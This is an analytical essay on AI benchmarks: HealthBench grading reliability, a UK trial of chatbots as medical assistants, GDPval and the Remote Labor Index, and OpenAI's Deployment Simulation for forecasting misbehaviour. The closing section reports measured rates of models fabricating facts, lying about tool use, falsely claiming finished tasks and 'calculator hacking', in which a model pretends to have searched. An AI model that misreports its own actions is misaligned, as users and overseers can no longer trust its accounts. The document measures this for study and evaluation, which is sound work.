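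The physicians disagreed with each other in 22.5% of cases. They considered the criterion met about 77% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.77² + 0.23², or about 0.65. Kappa is therefore roughly (0.775 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.36, which is low for a test that relies on physicians' judgment for its credibility.

OpenAI used macro F1 to measure how well the judge agreed with physicians. For the verdict "met", F1 combines the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that physicians agreed with and the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the judge also gave. Macro F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for "not met". GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. A judge that always answered "met" would score about 0.44, and physicians compared with each other scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation.

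GPT-4.1 can therefore substitute for one physician reasonably well on these 34 criteria. But a macro F1 close to the physicians' doesn't rule out a consistent bias, such as favoring answers that sound thorough.

The check also leaves out the criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations, which make up nearly all of the 48,562. Many of these are probably easier to grade, because whether an answer "mentions giving fluids" is less a matter of opinion than whether it was suitably cautious. The agreement figures don't show whether a second physician would have chosen the same criteria or given them the same points. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench because its physicians set the points without a stated rationale or a formal link to medical evidence.

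Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the causes of the disagreement and found that differences in physicians' strictness explained very little of it. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked necessary details, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. When medicine had no clear answer, the rate was 13.4%, so medical uncertainty seems to have made no difference. Writing fuller conversations might raise agreement somewhat, but it would also remove cases that test whether a model asks for missing details. Most of the disagreement remains unexplained. Some of it may come from physicians grading inconsistently, which cannot be measured because none of them graded the same case twice.

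Changing the judge can change scores so much that results from different judges shouldn't go in the same table. Inspect Evals reran part of HealthBench Hard with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.205, compared with the 0.02 OpenAI had reported, and o1 scored 0.180, compared with 0.08. The rerun covered only 250 conversations, but the standard errors were about 0.02, so sampling alone can't easily explain gaps this large.

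### Physicians' own answers, and the effect of length

OpenAI also asked physicians to write answers. They scored 13% without AI, 31% when working from answers by OpenAI's September 2024 models, and 48% when working from answers by its April 2025 models. The April 2025 models scored 49% by themselves. The Decoder reports that the physicians could improve the older models' answers but not the newer models' answers.

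The 13% score is poor evidence about what physicians know, because 39% of the criteria reward completeness. A doctor who replies in three correct sentences will miss many of the points, and most doctors don't write long chat messages to patients. The comparison with the edited answers is more informative, because the physicians editing them started from a full-length text.

Length affects comparisons between models as well. *MeditronFO* (2026) trained the Swiss model Apertus-70B on medical data, which raised its HealthBench score by 10.0 points. Its answers also grew from an average of 3,250 characters to 5,061, and a correction for length reduced the gain to 4.6 points. The correction comes from HealthBench's successor and subtracts a fixed amount for every character beyond 2,000:

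adjusted score = score − c × (length − 2,000)

With c = 0.0000294, an extra 500 characters lower a score by 1.47 points out of 100. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) uses a larger c of 0.0000784 for HealthBench Hard, which lowers the score by 3.92 points for the same 500 characters. On that benchmark, the medical model KMed-31B averaged about 4,100 characters per answer, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 1,700. Calculating backward from the adjusted scores gives about 42 points for KMed-31B and about 39 for GPT-5.6 Sol before the correction. After the correction, KMed-31B had 25 points and GPT-5.6 Sol had 41.

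The formula deducts the same small amount for a useful warning as for a polite filler sentence of the same length. At the lower rate, a 200-character warning about the kidneys loses 0.6 points for its length, but it adds 28 points if it earns 7 of 25 rubric points. Extra text therefore lowers an answer's score mainly when it earns no rubric points.

### HealthBench Professional and the 2026 scores

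In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional together with a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes the test as 525 cases in which a clinician asks the model for help, each with its own rubric. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review of the paper, reports that three or more physicians reviewed every example, each model answers eight times, and GPT-5.4 grades the answers.

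According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 beat physicians who had unlimited time and web access. OpenAI made both the test and GPT-5.4, which also graded the answers. The result may still be right, but grades from outside physicians would be stronger evidence than another run graded by GPT-5.4.

*Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) partly answers the complaint that such rubrics lack a basis in evidence. It used a language model and manual checks to compare the test's 1,135 criteria with clinical guidelines. Of the 985 criteria about medicine, guidelines supported 881 and contradicted 28. The other 76 had no clear support either way. Agreement with guidelines shows that a criterion is medically sound, but not that its point value is right.

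The following scores from November 2026 include the correction for length. The models ran without extended reasoning, so they can probably do better.

| Model | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.2 | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.0 | 57.8 |
| KMed-31B | 25.3 | 43.1 |

OpenAI reported scores on the original HealthBench of 67.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning, 59.8% for o3 and 32.0% for GPT-4o. The same models scored 95.7%, 92.8% and 88.7% on the subset that uses only the consensus criteria, so that subset leaves little room to tell good models apart.

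Newer models don't always score higher, so each one needs to be tested. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) extracted the conversations about mental health and found that Claude Fable 5 scored 0.591 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.620. Kimi K2.6 led with 0.627, while the newer Kimi K3 scored 0.568. The differences are small and could reflect shorter answers as well as worse ones.

*Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI uses both tests to measure progress in ChatGPT. Higher scores may therefore come partly from developers learning what earns points on the rubrics, and they don't measure whether patients benefit.

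### A trial with 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues directly tested how the public uses models. They registered their design and analysis plan in advance, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups had a chatbot running GPT-4o (340 people), Llama 3 (343) or Command R+ (314). The 301 people in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

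Participants read up to two of ten scenarios, which described everyday situations with causes ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They had two tasks:

- Choose the right level of care from five options: self-care, a routine doctor's appointment, urgent primary care, an emergency department or an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the correct choice.
- Name the medical conditions that they considered relevant. Four other doctors had drawn up the list of acceptable conditions, and one match was enough.

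The team collected 600 responses per group. It also gave the scenarios directly to the models, without a person in between.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one while talking with a participant | Chose the right level of care, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using these models did much worse than the models alone. In each of the three groups, at most 34.5% of the final responses named a relevant condition, and at most 44.2% gave the right level of care.

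The control group did better at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times those of the people with a chatbot. For example, if a third of the people with a chatbot succeeded, about 47% of the control group would. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care. About 43% of people across all the groups chose correctly, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

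The first task probably exaggerates the gap between models and people somewhat. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and since one match was enough, a model that listed more conditions had more chances to match. The question about level of care allowed only one choice, so it gives a fairer comparison. On that question, the gap was still more than 20 points for GPT-4o but small and not statistically significant for Llama 3.

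### Where the conversations broke down

The middle column of the table shows the first loss. A model given the whole scenario almost always named a relevant condition, but in conversation it did so only about two-thirds of the time. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the participant's first message left out important information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

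Two people given the scenario about bleeding around the brain described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only the second said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. GPT-4o advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model, but its failure was not asking the first person whether the headache had come on suddenly.

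Many participants also left relevant conditions out of their final responses even when the chatbot had named them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in participants' final responses. Participants thus did hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The models also made obvious mistakes. In one conversation, a chatbot recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number, although the participants were in the UK.

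### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues then checked whether simpler tests could predict these results. They took 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, that matched the conditions in the scenarios. For each of the three models and ten scenarios, they compared the model's score on the matching questions with its users' score on the scenario, which gave 30 pairs. The models usually passed the exam, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with their users' scores. In several pairs, the model scored above 80% and its users scored below 20%.

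The missing correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because some scenarios had few exam questions, with six for tinnitus and ten for bleeding around the brain. A score of 80% on six questions has a standard error of 16 points, which is enough noise to hide a correlation. The analysis also mostly compares scenarios, while someone choosing a chatbot wants to know whether models with higher exam scores give their users better results. Three models are too few to answer that. The large gap between exam scores and users' results doesn't depend on the correlation, and it is good evidence that passing the exam isn't enough.

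For the second check, GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both higher than the rates for people. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients were either all right or all wrong about the level of care.

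When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real participants scored only 2 to 3 points higher at choosing the level of care. For naming conditions, the simulated and real scores were unrelated. The tau-bench studies also found differences between simulated and real customers, but this comparison covered three models instead of one.

### What the trial means for HealthBench

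The participants used the chatbots between August and October 2024, so the models are now old. GPT-4o's 32.0% on HealthBench is less than half of GPT-5's score. A newer model might ask about the onset of a headache without prompting and end with one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably do better on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether their users will too. Their results support this doubt, because the models they tested could already name a relevant condition more than 90% of the time.

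The scenarios were also written texts, and the participants, who were paid £2.25, weren't ill. A real patient can feel where the pain is and answer questions that a scenario doesn't cover, which should help, but fear and pain could make the conversation harder. It is unclear which effect is larger, so 34.5% and 44.2% are not good estimates of how often real patients would succeed.

The main objection to this comparison is that the trial tested MedQA, not HealthBench. HealthBench has open-ended conversations, many with laypeople, and 12% of them specifically test whether the model notices missing information. It may well predict users' success better than exam questions do. But HealthBench grades one answer to a fixed conversation, so it can't show whether the user would have replied to the model's question or followed its advice.

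HealthBench may even reward some answers that make it harder for users to decide well. Completeness makes up 39% of its criteria and communication quality 8%, so adding a third or fourth possible condition can raise an answer's score, but people in the trial already had trouble choosing between two. Testing this would require giving people several models with different HealthBench scores and comparing the decisions people make with each.

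### Later studies with patients and clinicians

Trials with physicians show a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes three randomized trials. In the first, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the second, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In the third, by Everett and colleagues (2026), physicians with AI made better diagnoses than those with conventional resources, but again did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Medical training evidently helps people benefit from a model, but it doesn't guarantee that they make full use of what the model can do.

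Ravichandran and colleagues cite a deployment in real care by OpenAI and the clinic operator Penda Health. According to the two organizations, clinicians with an AI tool made 16% fewer mistakes in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. These results are closer to an outcome that matters than any benchmark score, but they concern clinicians, and OpenAI makes the model.

Evidence on patients is more limited. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes a study in which patients were less uncertain after using a symptom-assessment platform and used healthcare more appropriately. Such tools often lead the user through a series of questions, so people don't need to know what to mention. The result may not apply to a general chatbot that relies on the user to describe the problem.

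In a study published in *The Lancet*, 98 patients of a Boston clinic talked to a Google chatbot up to five days before an appointment. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that the chatbot's suggestions matched the confirmed diagnosis in more than half of cases. Physicians watched every conversation. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), they never had to stop a conversation for any of the safety reasons set in advance, but corrected or added to as many as six.

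No stops in 98 conversations is encouraging, but the true rate could still be about 3%, which would mean many dangerous conversations for a service with millions of users. The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it. Each patient was also about to see a doctor who had the transcript, whereas the people in Bean and colleagues' trial had to decide for themselves whether to see a doctor.

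## GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and grading by professionals

HealthBench's physicians wrote down what a good answer should contain, but professionals can also grade a model by comparing its finished work with a person's work on the same request. OpenAI's GDPval does this with tasks from 44 occupations, and the Remote Labor Index does it with 240 projects that people had already completed, mostly as paid freelance work. The two tests can give very different results for the same model. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten the human work in 71% of GDPval comparisons but on only 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects.

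### How OpenAI chose the tasks

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP) and, within each, picked the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total wages. GPT-4o labeled every duty in a government database of occupations as digital or not. An occupation counted as computer-based if at least 60% of its duties were digital, weighted by measures such as importance and frequency. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations, which include software developers, lawyers and audio technicians, together earn about $3 trillion a year.

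People with at least four years' experience in an occupation (14 on average) wrote the tasks based on their own work. For each task, they supplied a request, any files needed to fulfill it, and a finished piece of work. At least three reviewers then checked every task. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation, and the results below come from those 220.

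In one GDPval task, the model takes the role of a touring band's sound technician and has to draw a one-page stage plan as a PDF. The request describes what each of the five musicians plays, sings into and wants to hear. The model must also provide numbered lists of inputs and outputs. About two-thirds of GDPval's tasks come with files, such as spreadsheets, drawings or recordings. The model usually has to deliver a file too, most often a document, a spreadsheet or slides.

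The paper gives two averages for how long the 220 tasks take a professional, 6.7 hours in one place and 9.5 in another. Half of the tasks take five hours or less.

### Blind comparison with an expert's work

A grader who works in the task's occupation sees the request, the files and two or more unlabeled pieces of work, and ranks the work. Each model did every task three times and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average. Graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model, because the work from OpenAI's models had many dashes and Grok's occasionally included its name.

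Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original study. Graders judged its work at least as good as the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. By Miller's formula, the margin of error with 220 tasks is at most 6.6 percentage points either way. Claude was strongest on layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Appearance evidently had a large effect on the grades. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 made contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files as images before submitting them, and had it choose the best of four attempts. The squares disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

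In GDPval, agreement was 70.8% between two experts and 65.7% between an expert and an automatic grader built on GPT-5. The measure gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner, so two graders who chose at random among the three verdicts would score 56%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement is about 0.34 between experts and 0.23 between the automatic grader and an expert. The five-point gap is thus about a third of the experts' agreement beyond chance. These corrected values are rough because the real verdicts were not evenly split. The automatic grader was also less reliable on work by OpenAI's own stronger models, and it could not properly grade 12 of the 220 tasks.

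OpenAI recommends human graders for this reason. The latest human-graded results in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, are win-or-tie rates of 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro (60% wins and 14% ties) and 71% for GPT-5.2 (50% wins and 21% ties).

### GDPval with model judges

Most newer GDPval scores come from an adaptation by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The company gives each model the 220 public tasks, a computer with web access and up to 250 steps per task. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, one of three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5) then compares two models' work, and a Bradley-Terry calculation turns the verdicts into scores like Arena's. It reports these scores separately from its combined Intelligence Index.

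Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so these scores don't establish which of the three is best. The scale sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600, so Opus 5.5 should win about 82% of comparisons with it.

These comparisons don't include the human experts' work, so a score of 1866 can't show whether Opus 5.5 does the job as well as a professional, and nobody can convert it into a figure like GPT-5.2's 71%. Some of the public tasks also get easier over time for reasons unrelated to ability. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of them are written as if from a date that has now passed, such as a request for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, so a model working today can look up what happened.

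### Completed freelance projects

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought past work instead of commissioning new tasks. The team, from Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, paid 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork an average of $41 for a sample of past work. Each sample included the client's brief, the input files and what the freelancer had delivered. After adding projects from other sources and removing unsuitable ones, the team had 240 projects, and it keeps 230 of them private to prevent contamination.

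In one Remote Labor Index project, the client sends pictures of earbuds and wants a 3D model and five short product animations. Other clients want a browser game, an arrangement of a song or renderings of a redesigned bathroom. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5, and cost $633 on average, with a median of $200. The most expensive cost $22,500.

Three evaluators compare the model's work with the human's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. They can judge that it falls short, is as good as the human's, or is better. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a majority judge the model's work at least as good as the human's. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

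When the Remote Labor Index launched in October 2025, the agent Manus led with 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 2.1%, GPT-5 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. These gaps amount to a few projects and are weak evidence of which agent was best. Many failures were obvious, such as an 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes. About 18% of the deliverables had corrupt or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete.

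The Remote Labor Index's evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, compared with 70.8% for GDPval. This shows very little about their judgment of good work, because two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of the work would agree 94.2% of the time. The team's own checks are better evidence. Its members reviewed every pass, and two of them regraded 50 projects and found no work that the evaluators had wrongly failed. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as models improved and their errors became harder to spot.

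### From 2.5% to 41.3%

| Date | Leading model or agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives 16.1%, probably because it counts only the 230 private projects (37 of 230) rather than all 240 (38 of 240, or 15.8%). In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. With 240 projects, the margin of error on 41.3% is about six points, so Fable 5.2's 20-point lead is far too large to be due to chance.

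Scores have risen since launch partly because agents now have more time and better tools. The first agents that ran on Scale AI's computer-use system had one hour per project by default and little of the software the work required. By July 2026, models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and, when needed, a powerful graphics chip. A separate critic agent also inspected each piece of work and sent it back for revision. But more time and software don't explain the whole rise. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 already had a longer time limit and more programs when it scored only about 4%. In July, Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 with the same tools, although it also had three times the budget.

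The Center for AI Safety also tested whether a model judge could replace the human evaluators. The team adjusted the judge until its average pass rate on four older models matched the human rate of about 3%. The judge then passed GPT-5.5 17.9% of the time, compared with 6.3% for the human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 18.8% of the time, compared with 8.3%. In the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 had delivered a crude 3D model along with an attractive picture from an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file to see how crude it is, and current agents often can't operate the software well enough to do that.

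The judge still ranked the models much as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90. Model judges may therefore work well enough for a ranking like Artificial Analysis's, but the inflated pass rates are a good reason not to use them to decide whether a model has reached professional quality.

### Why GPT-5.2 scored so differently on the two tests

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
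| Origin of the tasks | Professionals wrote them from experience | Mostly paid projects for real clients |
| Typical human time | Median 5 hours | Median 11.5 hours |
| Brief | Contains or points to everything needed | Contains everything needed |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, drawings, web apps |
| Question for the grader | Which piece of work is better? | Is it as good as the human's, and would a client accept it? |

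Task length alone can't explain a gap of almost 70 points. Models did win less often on longer tasks in GDPval, but in the July 2026 results of the Remote Labor Index, their success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a person needed. Models fail at some jobs that a person does quickly, such as writing down the notes of a recording, and finish in minutes some that take a person much longer.

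The briefs don't explain it either, since both tests provide all the necessary information. The pass standard also doesn't seem much stricter on the Remote Labor Index. On GDPval, a model loses if its work is slightly worse than the expert's, even if an employer could use it, whereas a Remote Labor Index evaluator can overlook small flaws if the work still fulfills the brief as well as the human's did.

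The type of output better explains the gap between the two benchmarks' scores. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, which models learned to do well before they could edit video or build 3D objects. The Remote Labor Index excluded content writing because AI could already do many such projects, and this removed jobs that would have raised the models' scores. The index is therefore not a random sample of freelance work, and its 2.5% score at launch understated how much of that work AI could do.

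Which model is better can also depend on the kind of work. Claude Opus 5.5 beats Fable 5.2 by 36 points on Artificial Analysis' version of GDPval, but its automation rate on the Remote Labor Index is only about half of Fable 5.2's. A 36-point lead corresponds to winning 55% of comparisons, and the margins of error overlap, so the two models may be equally good at office documents. Fable 5.2 is clearly better on the Remote Labor Index, so a law firm and an animation studio could reasonably choose different models.

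### What the scores say about use at work

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time a model could save. Suppose a professional gives a task to the model, checks the result and does the whole task again if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's working time, R the time for checking, w the model's win rate and H the time the professional needs alone. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes, R was 109, w was 39% and H was 404. The total is 360 minutes, which makes the professional 1.12 times as fast, although the model alone was 90 times as fast. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the professional would have lost time.

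By this formula, a model has to win about 28% of comparisons before it saves any time. GPT-5.2's 71% would make the professional about 1.8 times as fast, if ties count as success and the other times stay the same. A model that never lost would make the professional at most 3.7 times as fast (404/109), because somebody still has to check the work. The formula understates the savings by assuming that a professional throws away a nearly finished report instead of correcting it. It also assumes that the professional always recognizes bad work, which probably overstates the savings, since experts agree on only 71% of verdicts.

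These savings are calculated rather than observed. A field experiment could time professionals on the same tasks with and without a model, and the results could be compared directly with the test scores. Existing field studies usually measure other outcomes, such as the error rates of Penda Health's clinicians, for which GDPval has no equivalent. The randomized trials with physicians also give reason to doubt that people get the full benefit of a model.

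The success rate on the Remote Labor Index doesn't directly measure savings either. In July, Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If it had spent the full budget every time, its 15.8% success rate would put the cost of each success at about $950, which is more than the average project cost with a human. The real cost was probably lower, because the team set the cap so that most projects would stay below it. Successes may also come mainly from cheaper projects. At launch, the six projects that Manus completed made up 2.5% of all projects but only 1.2% of the total value, or $1,720.

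Neither test lets the model ask questions or receive a client's comments, so both leave out much of what happens between a request and an accepted piece of work. A client who wants "something more modern" may not know what that means until the freelancer asks or shows a draft. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that depend on such contact. The critic agent comes closest to a demanding client, but it checks the work against a brief that is already complete. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Graders judged about 89% of the full-length requests to be as clear as professionals would expect, so these requests may be realistic for people who write careful instructions.

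The scores also count all failures equally. Other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work and rated about 29% of it unfit for use, including about 3% rated catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. In 23% of the ratings, they thought GPT-5 should have won. If GPT-5 lost 61% of comparisons, roughly one in 55 pieces of its work was catastrophic. A marketing department that reviews everything might accept that rate, but a clinic probably couldn't, and a higher win rate wouldn't necessarily reduce it. The time estimate doesn't include the harm from such mistakes, and GDPval didn't measure how often the human experts made them.

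Brand and Burnham expect models that do better on these tests to be more useful in practice, mainly to people who hand over well-defined pieces of their work and check the results. That seems right for GDPval's office tasks. Fable 5.2's 41.3% suggests that it is becoming true of design and multimedia work too, though a client would still have to reject the work on most projects.

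## Deployment Simulation and forecasts of misbehavior

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation forecasts how often a model will misbehave after release, for example by lying about a web search or helping someone plan violence. Before releasing a model, the company has it answer messages from recent ChatGPT conversations and counts the bad replies. After the release, it counts them again in real use to check its forecast. Success rates on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are not forecasts that can be checked against a later count of real events. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) describe the method and its results in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

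### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose ChatGPT is running GPT-5.2 and OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 would behave in its place. The method has five steps:

1. A program picks user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message (the conversation prefix) and deletes the rest, including GPT-5.2's reply.
2. GPT-5.4 writes a new reply to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the real ChatGPT.
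3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has been tracking.
4. The team adds any new kinds to its list and freezes the instructions for the model judge. The share of replies that the judge flags for each kind is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same judge grades GPT-5.4's real replies. The team then checks whether it missed any new kind of misbehavior, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how far off the forecast was.

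If the woman with the ibuprofen had asked GPT-5.2 her question, the simulation would keep her message and have GPT-5.4 answer it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) points out that the method could forecast any property of a model's replies, though bad medical advice wasn't one of the categories OpenAI tracked. A judge could check whether GPT-5.4's reply leaves out a warning about the kidneys.

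Deployment Simulation chooses messages at random from real conversations, which avoids a weakness of most benchmarks, whose prompts are not a random sample of any population. The sample doesn't cover all conversations, however. OpenAI used only those from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and it left out temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and any conversation with an attached file.

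### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven are kinds of harmful content, such as harassment or unsafe replies about self-harm. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking served as the judge and graded only the last reply in each conversation. For the check after release, the team used about 700,000 conversations from March 12 to 26, 2026.

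The table shows some of the results, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
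| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The team had publicly registered its forecasts and tests on March 6, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The table shows the April forecasts.

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two baselines that take less work to produce. The first assumes that GPT-5.4 will misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 did. The second uses OpenAI's existing safety test, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. It covers only nine of the categories. For each of these, the team fitted a line relating three earlier models' test results to their real rates of misbehavior, then used the line to predict GPT-5.4's rate from its test results.

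| Preregistered hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| The simulation is more accurate than assuming no change | Better in 11 of 20 categories, but not on the overall measure (p = 0.66) |
| The simulation is more accurate than Challenging Prompts | Better in 6 of 9 categories and on the overall measure (p = 0.047) |
| No new kind of misaligned behavior appears in 0.003% of replies or more | The audit found none |

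The second result is weaker than its p-value implies, because Williams and colleagues found a mistake in their Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the real rates, and correcting it made that baseline stronger. They therefore don't treat the result as confirmation of the hypothesis. For non-violent crime, though, the old test was misleading. GPT-5.4 made no mistakes on those prompts, which led to an estimate of 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0.

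The third result depends on the assumption that the audit always detects any behavior that occurs at least ten times. A behavior at the threshold rate would meet this condition, since it would occur about 20 times in 700,000 replies. The only evidence for the assumption is one case, in which the audit detected a known problem in an older model.

### Direction is easier than size

The simulation did best at predicting whether rates would rise or fall. Across the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the real rate of some kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Only four of the 13 cases came from GPT-5.4, and of those the simulation got all four right and Challenging Prompts got two. A forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*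 mistakenly attributes the percentages for all 13 cases to the GPT-5.4 study.

The two methods disagreed in five of the 13 cases, and the simulation was right each time. Three of the five were about extremism, where every model had passed all the challenging prompts. A test that every model passes can't predict a change in either direction, so much of the simulation's advantage comes from saturation in one category.

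A forecaster also doesn't know in advance which changes will be large. Across all 27 cases, including the small changes, the simulation was right in 20 (74%) and Challenging Prompts in 16 (59%).

Forecasting the size of a rate is harder. Across 60 forecasts for the three releases, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. A high correlation is easy to get because some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, assuming that rates wouldn't change was about as accurate as the simulation. The published rates give a correlation of about 0.87 for that assumption and 0.88 for the simulation, with a median error of about a factor of 1.5 for both.

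### Why the simulation did not beat "no change"

The preregistered measure, negative log-likelihood, grows with how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were true. For a forecast p and a real rate q, it is

loss = −[q × ln p + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

This measure depends mostly on errors in forecasting common behaviors. The forecast was too low by a factor of 3.5 for extremism and by a factor of 2.5 for fabricated facts, which are more common. Compared with a perfect forecast, the error on fabricated facts still adds about 40 times as much to the loss as the error on extremism.

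The fabricated facts category decided the comparison, since without it the simulation has a lower total loss than the assumption of no change. This doesn't show that the hypothesis was right, because leaving out "lying about tools", where the simulation did very well, would make its result much worse. With 20 categories, two or three of which outweigh the rest, the test was very unlikely to give a clear answer. The judge is also less precise on fabricated facts, according to OpenAI's safety report for a later model, GPT-5.6.

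Another explanation, from Williams and colleagues, is that many rates barely changed and the simulation has its own bias. The simulation was closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This difference is partly built in, since a forecast of no change has to be wrong where the rate changed a lot. Still, it suggests that a company could sensibly keep the old rate as its forecast unless the simulation shows a large difference between the old and new models.

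### An error by a factor of 21

In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched for something. A simulation of GPT-5.1's release, run after the actual release, showed that the audit would have caught this behavior, which is the best evidence that the audit works.

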